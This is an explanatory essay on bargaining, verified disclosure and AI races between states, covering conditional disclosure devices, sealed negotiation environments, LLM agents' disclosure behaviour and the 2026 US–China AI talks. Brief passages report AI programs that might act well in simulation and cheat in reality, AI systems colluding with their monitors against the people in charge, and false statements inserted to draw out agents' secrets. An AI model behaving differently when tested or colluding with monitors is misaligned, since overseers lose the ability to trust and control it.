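DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study such a crisis using a model adapted from the political scientists Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. Two states dispute territory worth 1. State 1 proposes a division. If State 2 rejects it, they fight, the winner takes all the territory, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. State 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. State 2 knows which it is, perhaps because it knows what its AI can do in a war, but State 1 does not. If they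 fight, a strong State 2 can therefore expect 0.6 and a weak one 0.2, while State 1 can expect 0.2 against a strong rival and 0.6 against a weak one.

State 1 has two offers worth considering. Either type will accept 0.6, so that offer always brings peace and leaves State 1 with 0.4. Only a weak rival will accept 0.2. With the low offer, State 1 keeps 0.8 if State 2 is weak and gets 0.2 from a war if it is strong. If *q* is the chance that State 2 is strong, the low offer is better for State 1 when

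0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* > 0.4, so *q* < 2/3.

State 1 makes the low offer whenever *q* is below two-thirds. Strong rivals then fight, and the war destroys 0.2 of value. When *q* is one half, for example, State 1 expects 0.5 from the low offer and 0.4 from the safe one, so it accepts an even chance of war. The paper's earlier version, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), gives the general rule. State 1 makes the low offer whenever *q* is less than the gap between the two chances of winning, divided by the sum of that gap and both sides' costs of war. Lower costs therefore make State 1 more willing to risk war. If each side's cost fell to 0.02, State 1 would make the low offer unless it was more than 91% sure that its rival was strong.

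### Proof that benefits only the other side

Now suppose a strong State 2 can prove its strength without losing anything. State 1 will respond by offering 0.6, the least a strong State 2 will accept. The states avoid a war, but State 2 gets only what it expected from fighting. State 1's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so State 1 gets the entire gain from avoiding war. A strong State 2 therefore has no reason to prove its strength, and it has a reason not to if the proof would expose even a minor secret.

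A strong State 2 would do better if State 1 did not make the final offer. If the two sides split the savings from peace equally, a strong State 2 that has proved its strength gets 0.7. Without proof, State 1 takes it for weak and offers too little, so State 2 fights and gets 0.6. State 2 therefore gains 0.1 by revealing its strength and will do so only if leakage reduces its payoff by less than that.

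Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, examine the general case in which the informed side never gains by revealing everything. Their main example is a buyer facing a seller who names a final price. If the buyer proves that a product is worth 80 to it, the seller will charge 80. Grossman's sellers, by contrast, set their own prices, so proving high quality earned them more. The usual unraveling argument depends on someone in every silent group preferring to reveal, and no buyer in this example would.

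Ali and colleagues find that almost any outcome is then possible. If there are many possible types and none is very common, every way of informing the receiver, from telling it nothing to telling it everything, has nearly the same average payoffs as some equilibrium of voluntary disclosure. The receiver can no longer work out from theory what silence means. In the crisis, both types of State 2 may stay silent, in which case State 1 learns nothing from silence and should keep its original estimate of *q*.

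They also show that a buyer gains nothing from full disclosure even if it sometimes gets to name the price, because it doesn't need to prove its valuation to make an offer. In war, bargaining power does give a strong state a reason to disclose, because State 1's prospects in a fight depend on how strong State 2 is. A strong State 2 that could make the final demand would ask for 0.8, and State 1 would have good reason to treat that demand as a bluff unless it had seen proof.

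### Revealing a range

The weaker bargainer can sometimes do better by revealing part of what it knows. *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions* (Glode, Opp and Zhang, 2018) gives the example of a buyer who values an asset at between 1 and 2 and a seller who values it at 0.5. If the buyer reveals nothing, the seller does best to charge 1.25 and loses a quarter of possible sales. If the buyer reveals only whether its valuation is above or below 1.25, the seller charges 1.25 when it is above and 1 when it is below, so a sale always happens and both sides gain.

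The same method can prevent a war. Suppose that State 2's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and that State 1 again makes a final offer. When State 1 raises its offer slightly, it gains 0.2 for each additional type of State 2 that accepts, but it gives more to every type that would have accepted anyway. It stops raising the offer once the accepting types cover a range of 0.2. If State 2 reveals nothing, State 1 therefore offers 0.4, and State 2 fights if its chance of winning is above 0.5. If State 2 reveals which half of the range it is in, State 1 makes an offer that every type in that half accepts, because each half is only 0.2 wide.

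| What State 2 reveals | Chance of war | State 1's average payoff | State 2's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Whether its chance of winning is above 0.5 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Its exact chance of winning | 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

State 2 needs to prove only a minimum, which is the easier kind of proof for AI capabilities. An inspector might certify that a state's cyber defences reach a certain grade without saying how far they exceed it. Glode and colleagues suggest that similar incentives may help explain why Moody's Analytics publishes credit ratings in broad grades when the borrower pays, but gives continuous scores to investors who pay for them.

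Glode and colleagues' results favour partial disclosure that leads to efficient trade, under some standard restrictions on what the receiver may believe. Ali and colleagues allow a wider range of beliefs, under which silence followed by frequent war is also an equilibrium.

The method is also fragile. Suppose leakage from any disclosure lowers State 2's payoff by just 0.01. In the upper half, State 1 offers 0.6, which is only what the strongest type expects from fighting. That type would lose 0.01 by disclosing, so it stays silent. State 1 can then offer slightly less to the types that still disclose, so the strongest of those stops disclosing too. This continues until nobody discloses. The unraveling runs in the opposite direction from Grossman's because State 1 never offers more than it must. To prevent it, State 1 would have to commit to a generous offer before seeing any evidence.

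### An inspection that exposes a weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton's own example adds a more serious drawback. State 2 has a weak point in one of two places, and State 1 thinks the two equally likely. State 1 can make a surprise attack on either place whether or not the states go to war over the territory. Suppose State 1 gains 0.05 and State 2 loses 0.15 if the attack hits the weak point, while State 1 loses 0.1 if it attacks the wrong place. State 1 would lose 0.025 on average by guessing, so it attacks neither.

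Inspectors measuring State 2's strength would also learn where its weak point was, and State 1 would then attack it. Even if the states split the savings from peace equally, a strong State 2 would get 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, less than the 0.6 it expects from war, so it refuses the inspection. State 1 still thinks its rival is probably weak, so it makes the low offer and the two sides fight.

This problem could arise with a neural network if the only way to prove what it can do is to hand over its code or all its parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that the parts of a network that show its strength may not be cleanly separable from the parts an enemy could exploit.

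Both states would accept an exchange in which State 2 admitted the inspectors and State 1 promised a fair division and no attack. But if State 2 discloses first, State 1 can break its promise, and if State 1 has to commit first to a fixed share, it may give a weak rival too much.

### Disclosing only to those who have bound themselves

Conditional disclosure means revealing information only if the other party has bound itself to an agreed use of it. DiGiovanni and Clifton model it with what they call devices. A device could be a computer program or a contract that fixes in advance what a player will reveal and do, depending on the devices the other players have chosen. The players choose their devices at the same time, and each device then follows two rules:

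- Reveal the player's private information to another player only if that player's device matches the agreed one.
- Carry out the agreed action if all the other devices match, and otherwise punish whoever chose a different one.

Each device checks what the other device is instead of waiting for the other side to reveal something. This prevents a standoff in which each side waits for the other to go first.

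In the crisis, the agreed devices could give State 2 a share equal to its chance of winning and forbid State 1 from attacking the weak point. The table compares this with the outcome if State 2 stays silent and State 1 makes the low offer.

| Type of State 2 | Silence: State 1 gets | Silence: State 2 gets | Agreement: State 1 gets | Agreement: State 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.2 (war) | 0.6 (war) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
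| Weak | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both types of State 2 gain. State 1 gains 0.1 if State 2 is strong and loses 0.1 if State 2 is weak, so on average it prefers the agreement only when *q* is above one half. If *q* is lower, State 2 can still get these terms by choosing a device that rejects every offer from a State 1 that has not signed. State 1 would then face certain war if it refused to sign, and war is worth 0.1 less to it than the agreement at any value of *q*. Without that threat, the agreement could instead give a weak State 2 only 0.2, so that nobody is worse off than before.

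The agreement also depends on proof, because without it a weak State 2 would claim to be strong to get the larger share. An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges covered devices that cannot verify private information. Those devices can support only agreements in which nobody would gain by lying about their type, a limit that verified disclosure removes.

### What the folk theorem proves

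A folk theorem describes every set of payoffs that some equilibrium of a game can produce. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with these devices, a set of payoffs is possible in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan would produce it if everyone's type were known. Second, each player *j* of each type *t* must expect at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it:

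*x*ⱼ(*t*) ≥ the most that *j* can expect when the others punish it without showing it their types.

For State 1, the right-hand side is what it expects to get from certain war, which is 0.6 − 0.4*q*. Any agreement that gives it more than this is possible as far as State 1 is concerned. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that fully efficient agreements, which waste nothing, are always among the possible ones.

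The punishment must not reveal information to the player that refused to sign. Suppose State 2's device disclosed its information to everyone and then went to war with State 1 if State 1 had not signed. State 1 could refuse to sign, learn where the weak point was and attack it. Refusal would then be worth 0.05 more, so the minimum that a workable agreement must give State 1 on average would rise by the same amount. This would rule out some agreements that are possible when punishers keep their information secret. With three or more states, the punishers may need to share their secrets with one another to coordinate, while keeping them from the state they are punishing.

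The theorem shows that a peaceful agreement exists, but the states may not reach it. Many wasteful outcomes meet the same two conditions. The states also have to choose the same agreement out of many, and they prefer different ones. State 1 and a strong State 2 both prefer peace to war if State 2's share is between 0.6 and 0.8. But if State 2 sets its device to accept no less than 0.75 and State 1 sets its device to offer no more than 0.65, the devices do not match and the states fight.

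Clifton calls this the problem of incompatible commitments and notes that better proof and firmer promises do not solve it. One suggestion is to add a second round of bargaining as a fallback if the first commitments clash. Here, the fallback might be to split the difference at 0.7. But if both sides expect that, each has a reason to start with a more extreme demand.

### A version for computer programs

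A device that cooperates only with an exact match is brittle, because two governments with the same intentions could write programs that punish each other over one extra line of code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a program that checks how other programs behave.

They build on program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Players submit programs that can read one another's code before acting. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a simple program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what that program would do to it. Without the small chance of unconditional cooperation, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

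DiGiovanni and Clifton's program applies this to private information. With a small probability ε, it discloses unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the others and discloses to a player that would disclose in return and carry out the agreement. All copies of the program share a source of random numbers, so they take the unconditional step together. They need to do so because a program may not be able to determine the agreed action until all the others have revealed their types.

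A cheat can sometimes profit from the unconditional step. The most it can gain on average is

(1/(1 − ε)² − 1) times the largest payoff in the game.

That is about 23% of the largest payoff when ε is 10%, and about 2% when ε is 1%. But a smaller ε makes the simulation longer. The programs stop only when two successive levels of simulation both draw the unconditional step, which takes 110 levels on average when ε is 10% and 10,100 when it is 1%. The number of calls also multiplies from one level to the next, so a practical version would need to store and reuse its answers.

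The programs must also not know whether they are in a simulation, because a program that knew could cooperate in the simulation and cheat in reality. Current AI models sometimes recognise tests, so this condition may be hard for them to meet. DiGiovanni and Clifton think neural networks could learn to play the program's role, but regard the method as an open question.

### Would the promises hold?

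DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the abilities their theorem assumes. One of these is the ability to make binding commitments. State 1 must be unable to attack the weak point after learning where it is, possibly for as long as the weak point exists. A program can control a payment or the release of a file, but few governments would let one control their armed forces, and a later government might reverse the promise.

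State 2 doesn't need to be certain, however. The agreement raises a strong State 2's payoff by 0.1 and a broken promise lowers it by 0.15, so State 2 should accept if it thinks the chance of a breach is below two-thirds. If an attack on the weak point would instead lower its payoff by 0.5, the chance would have to be below 20%. Conditional disclosure may therefore become practical for moderate secrets long before states would trust it with secrets their survival depends on.

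But State 1 gains 0.05 by attacking, so it will break its promise unless it would lose more than that by doing so. It could place a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if it attacks. Patell and Guest's doubt that money would deter a country enriched by AI applies here too. Clifton adds that firmer commitments could make matters worse by encouraging states to issue more threats. The same device that lets State 1 promise not to attack would let State 2 commit to a war that it would rather avoid if it were weak.

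### Could each side read the other's device?

The second assumption is that each side can read the other's device and knows that it determines what the other side will do. But a state might show one program and run another. Reading a program may also expose the secrets it is meant to guard. One answer is to keep the strategy code separate from the private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read one another's full code and report only the agreed decisions. The box would delete its contents if any copy tried to send out more.

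Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, consider full access to the other side's program a strong assumption. In practice, an agent may only be able to query the other system, or may know only that both come from the same company. In their model, each program acts on a belief about which program it is facing, and a designer decides how precise that belief can be. They ran experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. Greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

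This suggests that partial access might make some conditional agreements possible. But the Prisoner's Dilemma has no hidden strength or weak point, so the experiments test only whether programs can rely on one another's promises. Duclaux and colleagues also treat the cooperation in their experiments as a danger, because the ability to read each other's commitments could help an AI system and the one monitoring it collude against the people in charge.

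Both governments would have to build compatible systems before a crisis began. Commitments may be buried in a network's parameters, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents would understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinated. Clifton notes that a state in close competition may feel it cannot spare the time to build a more transparent AI system. AI systems may also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another.

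### Does strength determine who would win?

The third assumption is that the inspection can establish a party's type. This is easier in the crisis model than in practice, because everyone already knows State 1's strength and the evidence gives an exact chance of victory. A test of an AI system gives only a score, so two governments could accept the result and still disagree about who would win a war.

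Two states can disagree somewhat about who would win a war and still avoid one. Suppose State 2 has shown all its evidence and puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while State 1, after seeing the same evidence, puts State 2's chance at 0.6. State 2 wants at least 0.6 of the territory. State 1 expects to get 0.3 from war, so it will give up as much as 0.7, and they can make a deal. If State 1 put State 2's chance at 0.45, it would give up no more than 0.55 and they would fight. A deal is possible as long as the two estimates differ by no more than the combined cost of war, which is 0.2 here, so verification only needs to bring them that close. Capability tests also don't show how much loss a state is willing to bear or what it intends to do after the crisis.

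Clifton also suggests that a very advanced AI system might be unable to prove its type even if it tried. Its willingness to fight could depend on so many factors that the only way to discover it would be to run resource-intensive simulations of what the system would do in different situations.

### Showing strength without the weak point

If State 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, it would not need any promise about that weak point. With an equal split of the savings, a strong State 2 would then get 0.7 by disclosing and 0.6 by staying silent, so it would disclose, and unraveling would work as usual. This kind of partial disclosure demands much less of the two sides than conditional disclosure, so states should probably try it first. They could do so with an AI inspector that reports only a verdict on strength.

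Unraveling fails when the same fact determines both strength and exposure. DiGiovanni and Clifton's 2022 version describes a village whose warriors are camped on a mountain. Warriors higher up are tougher, so any proof of their strength is also a clue to their position. The attacker will send paratroopers to the most likely position, and the villagers want them to land as far from the village as possible. In equilibrium, only the roughly 38% of villages with warriors above a certain height reveal their position. The rest stay silent because the paratroopers will then land higher up, and all of these silent villages end up fighting. Villagers can reveal as much or as little as they like, but the weaker ones gain nothing by revealing anything. A cyber weapon that relies on a single unknown flaw may be similar.

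Conditional disclosure can also help where there is no weak point to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a contest in which two firms both pay what they bid but only the higher bidder wins, much as two developers might each spend heavily to win one contract. Suppose the contract is worth 0.8 to one firm and 0.6 to the other, and neither knows the other's figure. In one equilibrium, neither reveals its figure, the first firm spends 0.32 and wins, and the second spends 0.18 and gets nothing. If they could disclose conditionally, the second firm would stay out and the first would spend almost nothing. Over many such contests, each firm would earn about twice as much on average. A customer would see this as two suppliers agreeing not to compete, and competition law might well forbid it.

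### Negotiating inside a sealed environment

A spy who wants to sell a list of secret agents has the same problem as State 2. The buyer won't pay without checking the list, but has no need to pay after reading it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Schlegel and Sun (2025) use the spy example in *Conditional Recall* and point out that human buyers cannot choose to forget what they have read. An AI agent could forget the list if secure hardware erased its memory and prevented it from keeping a hidden copy.

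*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a negotiation on this basis. The name combines NDA (non-disclosure agreement) and AI. An inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into a sealed environment. The inventor's agent explains the invention in full, and the agents bargain over a price. If they agree, the environment releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If they don't, it deletes everything.

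Suppose an invention would be worth 0.8 with the investor's backing, and the inventor could earn 0.4 from it without the investor. Outside the sealed environment, the investor could take the idea without paying, so the inventor reveals nothing and earns 0.4. Inside it, their agents split the extra 0.4 equally, so the investor pays 0.6 and gains 0.2. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium once both sides have agreed to use such an environment and their agents make no errors. Errors do less damage if the investor's agent has a spending limit and the inventor's agent can refuse low offers.

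They also calculate how valuable a secret the hardware can protect. Several providers each hold part of the key, and *k* of them would have to collude to steal the secret. If each attempt has a 50% chance of exposing each colluder, and exposure brings a penalty *C*, the secret is safe up to a value of *C* when *k* is 1, 21*C* when *k* is 3 and 155*C* when *k* is 5. An inventor whose invention is worth more than the limit can still disclose part of it. These figures assume that the providers' chances of exposure are independent. The limit is also unreliable for military secrets, since a government could order the providers on its territory to cooperate and protect them from any penalty.

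The environment improves on partial proof by letting the buyer's agent see the whole thing. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, but finds after paying that it is an elephant. An agent that could look at the product would have known what else to ask. They also note that partial proof can give away too much. During the Second World War, just learning that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

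States could use a similar arrangement in a crisis, but the environment would output only a division of the territory. State 2's agent would show State 2's strength and weak point inside the environment. State 1 would never learn where the weak point was, so it would not need to promise not to attack it. If the output gave State 2 a share of 0.7, State 1 would know that its rival was strong. It might then go back on the division and offer 0.6. Even so, the states would avoid a war, and State 2 would do no worse than if it had stayed silent.

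If the negotiating environment were secure enough, a strong state that expected 0.7 would want to take part, so State 1 could reasonably treat a refusal as a sign of weakness. Unraveling would then resume, but only if the strong state expected to keep some of the savings from peace. If State 1 could always go back to its final offer of 0.6, a strong state would again be indifferent.

### Do AI agents know when it is safe to talk?

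An AI agent in such a negotiation also has to judge whether its environment is secure, using only what appears in its input. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten language models responded to different evidence about this. Each model played an inventor's agent answering an investor's questions about one of ten inventions. Another model scored how much the agent disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

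| What the agent had reason to believe | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a secure environment | 0.30 |
| It was in one, according to its instructions | 0.45 |
| It was in one, and a security check had passed | 0.47 |
| Its instructions said it was in one, but the check had failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven models disclosed more than they did with the instructions alone, one of them more than twice as much, but three disclosed less. In theory an agent in a secure environment should disclose everything, but the average score never reached half.

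Telling the models that the environment was secure, without evidence, raised disclosure by nearly half. This is more worrying for states, because a rival that could insert a false statement might draw out secrets. One remedy is to have ordinary software verify that the environment is secure before giving the agent any secrets, so the agent never has to judge this itself. That would protect the secrets, but it wouldn't make an overcautious agent disclose more.

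Bottazzi and Park simulated the security checks. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the scores may be out of date. They also report an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, in which players make alliances and secretly plan their moves. AI players allowed to negotiate in confidence exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances than in ordinary play, although confidentiality should have helped them form alliances.

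## Would revealing capabilities make a race between states safer?

Proof of strength can keep two states from fighting over territory. But in a race to build powerful AI, a state in a hurry may deploy a system that harms everyone, including itself. Even if unraveling led every state to reveal its capabilities, that disclosure could make such an accident more likely.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states racing to develop a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI or a new biological weapon.

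### Trading safety for speed

Each state has a research capability *x*, which depends on things like its wealth and military budget and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum. It also chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows the state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally.

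A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins and the technology works, it gets 1 − *η*, where *η* (eta) measures the enmity between them. When *η* is 0.9, a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1, which is not much better than a disaster. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two states' chances of winning, then

State 1's payoff = *P*₁*s*₁ + (1 − *η*)*P*₂*s*₂

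Risk of disaster = 1 − (*P*₁*s*₁ + *P*₂*s*₂).

The chance of winning depends on the lead in performance and on how decisive the race is, which Emery-Xu and colleagues write as *m*:

*P*₁ = 1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead)).

In a decisive race (one with a high *m*), a small lead almost guarantees victory. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. When *m* is 0, each state wins half the time regardless of its lead, so neither gains by skimping on safety.

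The model compares three situations. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability. In the second, each state knows only its own. In the third, both capabilities are public.

### A close race and a lopsided one

The equations are simplest when the race is perfectly decisive, so that the better performer always wins. Suppose that both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. The laggard would then win and get about *s* − *d*. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *η*)*s*. So the leader stays ahead as long as

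*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *η*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ *d*/*η*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose *η* is 0.9 and the leader's capability is 1.0. If the laggard's capability is 0.91, the gap is 0.09, so the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90%. The gap grows to 0.9 if the laggard's capability is 0.1, in which case the leader chooses a safety level of 1 and the risk is zero.

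When each state knows only its own capability, the leader can't adjust its safety level to the size of its lead. In a perfectly decisive race, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *η*), or about 0.53, whatever its rival's capability. When each state knows neither its own nor its rival's capability, both choose the same safety level, which is 0.8 if capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation.

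| What the states know | Risk when capabilities are 1.0 and 0.91 | Risk when capabilities are 1.0 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 47% | 47% |
| Both capabilities | 90% | 0% |

Risk is lowest on average when states don't know their own capabilities, because a state that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this situation is never riskier than one in which each state knows only its own capabilities. The result is of little practical use, since governments and companies can hardly avoid learning roughly how good their own AI is. The realistic choice is between keeping that knowledge private and making it public.

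### When is public knowledge safer?

Neither state chooses how close the race is, so Emery-Xu and colleagues average the risk over all possible pairs of capabilities. With *η* at 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below about 6, and private knowledge is safer above that.

Decisiveness matters so much because it determines how a close rival affects a state's caution. If two states know they are equally capable, the payoff formula implies that each chooses a safety level of 2/(*mη*), up to a maximum of 1. When *η* is 0.9, they take no risk if *m* is 2, but the risk is 26% if *m* is 3, 63% if it is 6 and 89% if it is 20. Secrecy weakens this response, since a state that doesn't know its rival's capability has less to gain from a small cut in safety.

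Public and private knowledge can produce similar average risks even when the risks for a particular pair of states differ hugely. In the perfectly decisive race, the formulas give an average risk of about 49% in both cases, because the close races and the lopsided ones almost exactly offset each other. If capabilities could go as high as 1.8, the average would be 42% with public knowledge and 37% with private knowledge. A wider range makes dangerous races rarer in both cases, but more so with private knowledge, where a dangerous winner is a weak state that happened to meet an even weaker one. With public knowledge, any two closely matched states will race dangerously, however strong they are.

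Enmity and the loser's ability to cause a disaster also raise the risk, whatever the states know. In the close race above, reducing enmity (*η*) from 0.9 to 0.3 would lower the risk from 90% to 70%. The loser could cause a disaster by, for example, testing its own system before the race ends. If both states' safety counted equally, the risk in the first row of the table would rise from 20% to 56%, because each state would bear the full disadvantage of its own caution but determine only half of the overall safety.

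It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as researchers become more certain about how to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident. Despite reassuring calculations, some US physicists still worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, but the United States later went ahead with it.

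In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That argument is weaker now. If AI speeds up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, a small lead may grow quickly, which would make the race more decisive and public knowledge more dangerous. But rivals can learn a lot from each other's released models, and a state that comes second by a few months may lose much less than *η* = 0.9 implies.

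### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, one for each combination of private or public knowledge and a large or small gap. One case begins in 1957, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built up its arsenal. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information might have prevented a dangerous race.

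Disclosure might have calmed the race, but the Soviet Union would have had to prove that it was weak, and it had good reason not to. The United States also kept building after it learned of that weakness, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The case is better evidence that an unverifiable boast can backfire than that disclosure would have calmed the race.

When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, it publicly showed that it was slightly ahead of the United States. The United States had not been hurrying its own satellite programme, but it began to after Sputnik. Its first attempt failed in December, and it reached orbit in January. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. Most countries without nuclear weapons accept a treaty that keeps them from building any, and everyone knows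 how far they are behind the nuclear powers.

These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and other explanations are possible. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons also received civilian technology and feared retaliation. The missile race was mostly about the number of missiles, so it provides little evidence about whether either side skimped on safety.

### Agreements, attacks and proof of safety

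Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the states in their model can't choose what to disclose. Their formulas nevertheless suggest that both states would prefer secrecy when they are close and openness when they are far apart. In the close race, secrecy gives the leader 0.53 and the laggard 0.05, while public knowledge gives them 0.10 and 0.01. In the lopsided race, public knowledge gives them 1 and 0.10, about twice what each gets under secrecy.

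The two states would have to know the gap between their capabilities to know whether they prefer disclosure. An AI inspector could compare them and announce only wide gaps, but then both states would infer from silence that the race was close. Outside the model, leaders and laggards may also have different reasons to accept or refuse inspection.

The states in the model can't make agreements either. Suppose both states in the close race promised to be completely safe. The leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.10 to 1, while the laggard's would rise from 0.01 to 0.10. But if the laggard secretly cut its safety level to 0.9, it would win and get 0.9. So before anyone deployed the technology, each side would want proof that the other was keeping its promise.

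An inspector who tests a finished AI model measures something closer to performance than to underlying capability. A state might score well because it has better researchers or because it skipped six months of safety work. Its rival would want to respond differently in each case, but couldn't tell them apart from the score alone. Verified information about safety, or at least about the effort spent on safeguards, could distinguish them.

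Knowing each other's capabilities could still help the states negotiate. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest identifying laggards that have little chance of winning and offering them technology or money to stay out of the race. A leader that credibly promised to share the benefits of AI would also lower *η*, since its rival would lose less if the leader won.

The model's most serious omission may be the laggard's option to attack. In the lopsided race, the modelled laggard relaxes because its position is hopeless. But with *η* at 0.9, it expects a payoff of only 0.1 even if the leader is perfectly careful, so it would prefer any attack on the leader's data centres that promised more. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a rival may attack to prevent a shift in power, and cite a model of nuclear programmes in which the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence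 of a programme does. An inspection that proved a state was a year from decisive superiority would provide that estimate.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a different conclusion about close races. In its model, a laggard that is fairly close and very hostile gambles on unsafe technology to gain an advantage, but the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. According to the same analysis, making a technology safer can lead states to use it less carefully, which may cancel some or all of the benefit. Results like these depend heavily on details such as who can deploy and when, so governments shouldn't treat any single threshold, including *m* = 6, as a guide to policy.

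### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake, have begun to talk about AI, but not about checking each other's claims. President Trump and President Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round had taken place by the time Xi visited Washington in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

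The September visit made the talks more formal. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The item on AI includes no inspections, tests or exchange of data about either country's models.

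Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American hopes for the dialogue in a speech on November 10. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. If both countries tested their models in similar ways, they could later make claims on a common scale. Sharing methods also lets each side improve its own safety without revealing how capable it is. According to the model, sharing methods before revealing capabilities is the right order if the race is close. But neither country would learn from shared methods alone how the other's models had scored.

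A government may be unable to check a warning it receives through the incident channel, but the warning could still be believable because both sides want to contain a real accident. Silence is harder to interpret, since a government might keep an incident secret to avoid revealing an advanced model. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. Until the two sides agree on which incidents they must report, neither can infer much from the other's silence.

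Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xi called for the countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

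The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because a state would have to show that none of its weapons could act without a person, and a software change could quickly invalidate that proof.

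As of early December, neither the September arrangements nor the public accounts of Shenzhen include a way to check a claim about capability. Each government can test the other's released models but must rely on intelligence for the rest. BigGo Finance reported that the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the summit. In the model, a wider gap that both sides can see makes a race safer. Export limits may widen the gap, but they may also increase enmity, and without verification China could still believe it was close enough to win.

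## Should disclosure be required by law?

The United States and China can each order companies on their own territory to reveal what their AI can do, but neither can order the other country to do so. Grossman distinguished a law against lying, which punishes sellers for false statements, from a "positive disclosure law", which makes them reveal particular facts. Unraveling needs a law against lying, or a substitute such as an enforceable guarantee, because buyers learn nothing from the label "at least six apples" if a seller can print it on an empty box. If checking is free and buyers are sceptical, a positive disclosure law is unnecessary, since sellers already reveal what they know.

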